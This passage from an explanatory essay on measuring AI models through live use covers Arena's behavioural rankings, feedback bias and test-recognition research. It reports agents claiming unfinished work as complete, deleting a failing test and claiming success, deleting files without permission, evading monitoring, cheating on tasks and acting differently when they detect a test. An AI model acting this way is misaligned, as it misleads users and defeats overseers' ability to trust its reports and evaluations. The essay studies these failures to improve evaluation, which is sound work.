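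Random assignment doesn't make Arena's users typical. Writing and debugging code made up about 26% of the tasks in the launch week, far more than programming's share of ChatGPT messages. Most Agent Mode users also started by handing over a whole task rather than asking for advice. Arena now publishes separate indexes for coding, knowledge work and chat, which helps, but someone who wants to talk through a job offer still differs from most of the people who produced the data.

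The results are also specific to models working inside Arena's own harness, the software that gives them tools and instructions. When Arena tested 21 combinations of model and harness on coding, the harness significantly affected cost even where success rates were similar.

A less obvious problem is missing feedback. Suppose models A and B each complete 60 out of 100 tasks, and half of each model's satisfied users press "approve". A's failures are easy to notice, so 30 of its 40 disappointed users press "disapprove". B's are harder to notice, and only 10 do. Among users who pressed a button, A has a success rate of 50% and B has 75%, although they did equally well. The two groups of users were alike at the start, but how noticeable each model's failures were affected who left feedback.

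Failed sessions can distort the results in a similar way. According to Arena, its system may switch to another model if a response is likely to fail and leave the session unusable. This helps the user, but if Arena left those sessions out of the first model's results, or credited them to the replacement, a model that often failed would look better than it should. The safest rule is to count every session towards the results of the model Arena first assigned to it.

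Users can also approve work that is wrong. In its launch data, Arena found agents that left part of a job undone and presented the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". If our treasurer doesn't notice the remaining duplicate, she may press "approve" and thank the model, which will then score well on both signals. Other faults appear only after the session. A tenant may be happy with a letter to their landlord and learn a week later that it cited the wrong law.

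### Signals that rewarded the wrong thing

Arena's first steerability score measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. If one model makes 20 mistakes in 100 replies and fixes 16, and another makes 5 in 100 and fixes 3, the first scores 80% and the second 60%. But the first model's users have to correct it four times as often, and they are left with four unfixed mistakes instead of two.

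Arena changed the score on 30 September. It said the newest models needed fewer corrections, but the old score gave them no credit for this. The new score covers every reply that Arena can judge, so models get credit for being right the first time. Repeated corrections of the same problem lower the score more than one correction that the model resolves immediately. If the score were simply the share of replies that users didn't have to correct, the two models would score 80% and 95%, which is a more sensible order.

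The new score is a better measure of overall quality but a worse measure of steerability in the ordinary sense. A model that rarely makes mistakes can now score well even if the ones it does make are hard to get it to correct. Someone who plans to revise a document many times might want separate scores for overall quality and steerability. The new score still depends on users noticing mistakes.

The bash signal had a similar fault. It counted how many attempts a model needed after an error, so a session without errors received no credit. It also treated any later command that worked as a recovery, so a model that failed to install a program and then listed the files in a folder counted as having recovered. The rules for detecting errors sometimes counted a search that correctly found nothing as a failure, and missed real errors when the model had chained several commands together.

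On 12 October Arena renamed the signal Bash Reliability and began counting failures per command. Suppose two models each run 100 commands. The first fails ten times, but succeeds on the next attempt each time. The second fails only three times, all in a row, before succeeding. The first model would do better on the old score because it recovers in one attempt rather than three, but the second would do better on the new one because its failure rate is 3% rather than 10%.

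A model can lower its failure rate per command by running many trivial commands. If the first model also listed the contents of 100 folders, its rate would fall from 10% to 5% without any improvement in its work. Developers probably wouldn't make a model do this on purpose, but training it to lower this rate could produce the behaviour.

An LLM judge now identifies which commands failed through the model's own fault. Its judgments take into account each command's purpose and what went wrong, so they should be more accurate than the old rules. But LLM judges have biases. In September Arena reported that they prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. The bias may be smaller here, because whether a command failed is a more factual question than which of two answers is better. Arena could check this by having programmers label a sample of commands from each company's models.

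These revisions also count in Arena's favour, because it found the faults, explained them publicly and corrected them. Many benchmarks never get that much attention. But anyone who chose a model in August for its steerability score relied on a number that Arena no longer defends.

### The November index

On 18 November Arena replaced the ranking with the Agent Arena Index, which weights four signals equally: task completion (the new name for confirmed success), praise against complaint, steerability and bash reliability. Arena dropped tool hallucination, perhaps because the best models now rarely invent tools. It had said in June that it would retire signals that stopped being relevant.

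Dropping it raised the share of the index that depends on users' reactions from three-fifths to three-quarters. These three signals also overlap, since a user pleased with a result may approve it, praise it and have nothing to correct. Arena's help page still gives the older definitions of steerability and bash reliability in places, so even a careful reader could easily misunderstand what the scores now measure.

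Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) shows how much the choice of signals matters. The edition of 22 November draws on 1,064,228 sessions with 69 models.

| Model and setting | Coding Index | Task completion | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,291 | 1,293 | $2.17 |

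Fable leads Sonnet by 158 points on the index but is 8 points behind on task completion, so its lead must come from the other signals. Perhaps its users had to correct it less often and were happier with the code, which could well be worth paying for. But if a buyer only wants the job done, Sonnet looks about as good at a quarter of the price. Nobody has shown that praise and task completion deserve equal weight, and buyers could reasonably weight them differently.

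The new Coding Index scores look like the ratings in Arena's vote-based ranking, but they don't come from battles. A 107-point lead in that ranking would mean winning about 65% of votes, while the same lead on the Coding Index doesn't show how often a user would prefer one model's work to another's.

The two kinds of ranking can also disagree. Gemini 4 Carbon was first in the text ranking on the same date but seventh on the Coding Index. Both rankings could still be right, because writing a good answer and carrying out a long coding job with tools are different tasks. A fair test of votes against behaviour would collect both for the same work, then check some weeks later which had better predicted whether the code still ran.

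### Failures that users miss

In October Arena introduced another ranking, the Alignment Index, which checks agents' sessions for three kinds of failure. An unauthorised action goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed. False attribution means crediting the user with something the evidence contradicts, such as approving a change. Deceptive completion means saying a task is finished when it isn't.

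The first edition of Arena's comparison covered 27 models over 90,000 sessions. Arena reported that newer generations did better and that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't. Users' approval is least reliable in these cases. If a model says it has tested a program and the program seems to work, the user has little reason to complain.

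Zhang's study found similar behaviour outside Arena. In the public part of the data, 1.8% of sessions contained a severe case of overselling success, and 1.9% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. One agent that had to convert a set of software tests deleted a test it couldn't get to work, then announced that it had converted the tests, which would have satisfied a user who read only the final summary.

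Failures this rare are hard to use for ranking. If Arena's 90,000 sessions were spread evenly across the models, each would have about 3,300. Arena couldn't reliably tell a model that failed in 2% of its sessions, or about 67, from one that failed in 1.5%. The index can identify a model that is much worse than the others, but small differences near the top could be noise.

Labelling is also difficult. Deleting a temporary file may be ordinary tidying or an unauthorised action, depending on what the user said an hour earlier. At the June launch, about 8% of recent sessions had at least a million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) of input in their final turn. No person can read many sessions of that length, so the labels will depend heavily on software.

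### How developers use live data

Developers have more evidence of users' behaviour than Arena does, because they can observe people using their products. The strongest method is a user trial, also called an A/B test, in which the developer gives a new version to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. Random assignment gives it the same advantage as Arena, and its participants are the product's actual users. However, a developer can usually test only its own models, and outsiders rarely see the results.

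Large trials can detect small differences. If 60% of users normally return the following week, a developer with 100,000 people in each group could measure a difference in that rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. So a big company's main difficulty is deciding what to count.

Thumbs-up rates are easy to collect but depend on who bothers to click. Suppose a model satisfies users with 8,000 of every 10,000 answers. If 2% of satisfied users and 6% of dissatisfied ones click, the developer receives 160 thumbs up and 120 thumbs down, an approval rate of 57%. Now suppose a friendlier version satisfies no more users, but 4% of the satisfied ones click because of its warmth. The approval rate rises to 73%, and the developer may believe the model is much better.

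Retention, the share of users who come back, can be measured without asking anyone to vote. It is a sensible measure of quality if people can easily switch to a rival, because they tend to leave a model that wastes their time. But it is hard to interpret for a single conversation. A user may stay away for months because the model wrote a good retirement speech and they need nothing else, or come back every evening because their tax question is still unresolved.

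Developers can also test a new model on samples of real chats before releasing it. They take a conversation, remove the last answer and have the new model write its own, which a judge compares with the original. This lets them test the model on realistic requests without exposing users to it. However, it works for only one reply at a time, because the user's next message responded to the old answer. To continue the conversation, the developer needs a simulated user, which has the problems described earlier.

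Companies monitor live use to look for misconduct by their models as well as to measure satisfaction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of models used inside the company, along with simulated deployment, fixed tests and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Staff can find problems before the public does, but they are more expert than most users and ask for different things.

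### Privacy and outside checks

Real sessions are useful evidence partly because people bring real work to them, but that work contains private information. In late October, Arena began letting users connect Gmail, Google Drive, a calendar and other services to Agent Mode. A session may therefore include a customer's complaint or a colleague's salary, though neither person agreed to take part in an evaluation.

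Before Arena shares conversations with developers, it uses software to remove personal and sensitive details. This reduces the privacy risk, but deleting names doesn't always make a text anonymous, since a plan to close the only bakery in a village still identifies its owner.

Protecting privacy makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. A researcher can recalculate the text ranking from the votes and Arena's published code. To check a behavioural score, the researcher would also need the sessions, which show whether a user complained or a command failed. Arena has promised to publish recalculated scores for the two signals it revised, which would show how the changes affected the ranking but not whether the labels were right.

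Zhang's study is easier to check because it draws partly on a public dataset and links to full transcripts, but it lacks random assignment. Arena could combine some of the advantages of both by asking a random sample of users for permission to publish their sessions. People with confidential work would refuse more often, so the published sample would be unrepresentative, but outsiders could still use it to check how accurate the labels are. Arena could also give independent researchers access to the private sessions under a confidentiality agreement.

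Outside checks matter more because Arena has a commercial interest in the results. It sells evaluations to developers and offers a product called Max, which chooses a model for each request. In October it advertised a version of Max with "frontier performance in Agent Arena" and 37% lower costs than top models. The claim may well be true, but Arena made the product, chose the signals and holds most of the data.

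### The risk of rewarding engagement

Users' reactions can reward flattery, as they did with the GPT-4o update. Training for return visits can too, since Cheng and colleagues found that flattery makes people more willing to return. It may also produce a model that encourages people to rely on it.

Arena's signals are somewhat safer here because none of them rewards long sessions or return visits. A model that keeps the treasurer talking for an extra hour gains nothing unless she approves or praises the result. Bash reliability also doesn't depend on pleasing the user. But praise makes up a quarter of the index, and Agent Mode users who come to Arena for free access to strong models may be easier to please than people who pay for them.

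Developers could make it much harder for a model to score well through flattery alone by contacting a random sample of users a week later. They could ask whether the code still works, whether a landlord returned a deposit, or whether advice about a sister made things better. This would be slower than counting votes. Many people wouldn't reply, and those who did would sometimes misjudge why things had turned out as they did.

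## Do chat models act differently when they recognise a test?

Sometimes they do. Recent chat models are good at distinguishing tests from real conversations when researchers ask them to, and telling some models that a conversation is a test makes them refuse harmful requests more often. It is still unclear how much this distorts chat scores in general. Tests rebuilt from real conversations give models far fewer cues that they are being tested, and they forecast many kinds of bad behaviour fairly well, though some forecasts are far off.

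Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It can distort a score even if the developer hasn't gamed the test, because the model itself responds to signs that a conversation is artificial. For example, a sycophancy test might use a tidy message in which the user states one false belief and asks whether the model agrees. A real user might mention the same belief halfway through a rambling message about something else. If the model is more careful with the tidy message, the test will make it look less sycophantic than it is in real use.

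Developers can make tests easier to recognise by training on similar material. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that, on one set of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 20% of cases near the start of the later stage of its training and in 80% by the end. Anthropic said those scenarios closely resembled ones it had used in training.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks, and even if it does, it may give the same answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. The claim that a model recognises tests and the claim that it acts differently in them therefore need separate evidence.

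### Can models recognise a test?

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. Nine leading models judged whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test or from real use. Their scores, known as AUROC, give the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

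Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the user seemed to need the answer or to be measuring the model. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's earlier ones.

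Some of this success may come from crude differences between the two groups. About 76% of the tests were chats rather than agent sessions, compared with 56% of the real conversations. A model that called every chat a test and every agent session real would score about 0.60. The models scored much higher, but the figures don't show how well the models would recognise a carefully written chat test.

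*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports a starker contrast in OpenAI's own data. When GPT-5.2 classified transcripts of its own work, it labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. Most of the conventional tests involved maths, coding or agents, so they were probably easier to spot than tests based on ordinary chat would be.

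### Do they notice unprompted?

Researchers can look for remarks about testing in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. GPT-5.2 made such remarks in 26.8% of OpenAI's tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) and in 0.018% of real conversations. The absence of such remarks is poor evidence that a model can't recognise a test, because GPT-5.2 made none in the maths and coding tests but recognised nearly all of them when asked.

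Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave each of six open-weight models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and collected three replies per prompt. An LLM judge found no hint of test recognition in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. Yet a simple measure of internal activity separated honesty-test prompts from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Across prompts, that measure correlated only weakly (always below 0.19) with whether the model would mention a test.

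The internal signal may partly reflect the wording of benchmark questions rather than recognition of a test. Heidari and colleagues also report results from the layer of each model where the signal was strongest, which somewhat overstates the result.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example closer to everyday chat. In a simulated conversation spanning many months, a user became heavily dependent on the model. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting they turn to friends, family and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words described the exchange as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". The tool's descriptions could be wrong, and the activity came from an early version of the model. Even if this description is right, one conversation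 can't show whether the model would have treated a real user differently.

### Do their answers change?

The clearest way to find out is to send the same request with and without a sign that it is a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) did this with 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. The researchers added various notes to the requests and measured how often four open-weight models refused. The table shows the change in refusal rate, in percentage points, compared with no note.

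| Note added to the request | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| This is a formal safety test | +13.8 | +3.9 |
| The same information as a configuration tag | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| A safety team reviews the logged replies | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| The company logs replies to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |

The strongest note changed the outcome, on balance, for about one harmful request in seven. In English alone, the increase was 10.6 points. Mentioning a safety team had a larger effect than mentioning logging alone, which suggests the models responded to the prospect of a safety check and not just to monitoring.

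This is good evidence that information about testing can change behaviour, but weaker evidence about what happens when a model recognises a test unaided, because a note about a safety test may act as an instruction to be careful. The four models were also fairly small by current standards, and those with a reasoning mode had it switched off. Garg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that recognising a test had limited effect on behaviour when models expressed that recognition in words. Anthropic likewise reported "only modest behavioral effects" for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, although that model mentioned testing significantly more often than earlier ones.

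The effect may be growing in the newest models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added one line about a benchmark to an agent task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single agent task, so it is only weak evidence of what might happen in conversation.

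Anthropic's latest audit figures are harder to interpret. Using evidence from inside Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model classified 43% of audit transcripts as containing a substantive choice shaped by test recognition, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Another blogger, cheema (2026), objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection seems fair, because the 43% could reflect large improvements in conduct or small changes of wording.

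Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In some transcripts from the early version of Mythos 5.1, the internal evidence suggested that the model took a request to be a fake meant to test whether it would refuse, but it complied anyway. A model may do something in an apparent simulation that it wouldn't do with a real person, and the test then makes it look worse than it is.

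There is much less evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's honesty or sycophancy. Heidari and colleagues measured whether models recognised an honesty test, but not whether they answered more honestly as a result. Researchers could easily adapt Garg and colleagues' experiment to sycophancy by sending a model the same false claim with and without a note about testing and counting how often it agreed. Until someone does this for current models, nobody can say how much to discount a good sycophancy score.

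*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves that test scores alone can't reveal the gap between how a model behaves in tests and how it behaves in use, so additional ordinary tests won't settle whether models act differently when they recognise a test. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests in a test might refuse 95% or 80% of those from real users, and its test score would be the same.

### Rebuilding tests from real conversations

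OpenAI's remedy is to test an unreleased model on past conversations by having it write a new answer in place of the old one. The user messages in these tests all come from people rather than a simulator.

An LLM judge checks the new answers for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, from hateful content to false claims about finished work. Another program searches for kinds of misconduct that aren't on the list. OpenAI uses the share of answers showing each behaviour to forecast how often it will occur after release. It later applies the same judge to real conversations with the released model and compares the results.

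Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software first removed account identifiers and other identifying details. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for those.

GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the rebuilt conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real ones. But this was an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. A new model normally takes over from an older one, and Li and colleagues found that traces of the older model remained even after they regenerated up to nine messages. These traces may not matter much in practice. When GPT-5.4 took over GPT-5.2's conversations, it mentioned a test in its reasoning about 2.7 times per 100,000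 replies, compared with 2.2 times after its release.

### How good were the forecasts?

The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If a behaviour really occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 7. That is useful for spotting large changes, but the errors varied a lot. These are some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

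| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools' actions about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But it predicted that the last three behaviours would become less common, and all three became more common. The largest error, a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

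Williams and colleagues compared their rebuilt conversations with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They checked how often each method correctly predicted whether rates of disallowed content would rise or fall across three releases. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the rebuilt conversations were right in 12 of 13 cases and the existing tests in 7. With smaller changes included, the rebuilt conversations were right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16.

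The new method forecast 11 of the 20 behaviours more accurately than the simpler assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2, and the other nine less accurately. On average it was no more accurate, so the study's main hypothesis failed. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. But the developer learns which behaviours those are only after release.

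OpenAI also changed its forecasting method for GPT-5.4 after the model came out. It had registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, and it filed new ones using the improved method in April. The team had not yet looked at the results, so the April forecasts were still a fair test of the method, but they don't show what OpenAI could have predicted on release day.

Most of the largest errors seem fixable. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' real messages again, the rates of some behaviours still differed a lot from those in ChatGPT, evidently because the test software didn't reproduce the product closely enough. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI says it has since dealt with the main suspected cause, and future forecasts should show whether it has.

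Outsiders can use the same method with public conversations, but less accurately. With 100,000 chats from WildChat, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's recent data. Using the WildChat results, outsiders could identify the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, so a newer public collection might give more accurate results.

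### What old conversations can't show

Each test covers only one new reply, since the user in an old conversation can't respond to it. In early experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating further messages, but harms that build up over weeks, such as emotional dependence, seem hard to measure from one reply. People also start using a better model for new tasks, which older conversations won't include.

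An accurate forecast doesn't prove that the judge is right, either. OpenAI uses the same judge before and after release, so a fault that the judge always misses will be absent from both counts, and the forecast will still look accurate. To detect misconduct such as deception, the judge relies partly on the model's written reasoning, so it could miss a model that recognised a test or deceived a user without mentioning it there.

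The biggest gap is in detecting rare failures. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. More than a billion people use chat models, so such a failure could still harm many of them.

Developers therefore still need artificial tests that provoke rare and serious failures, and those are among the tests that models recognise most easily. One possible answer is to suppress that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's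 internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have.
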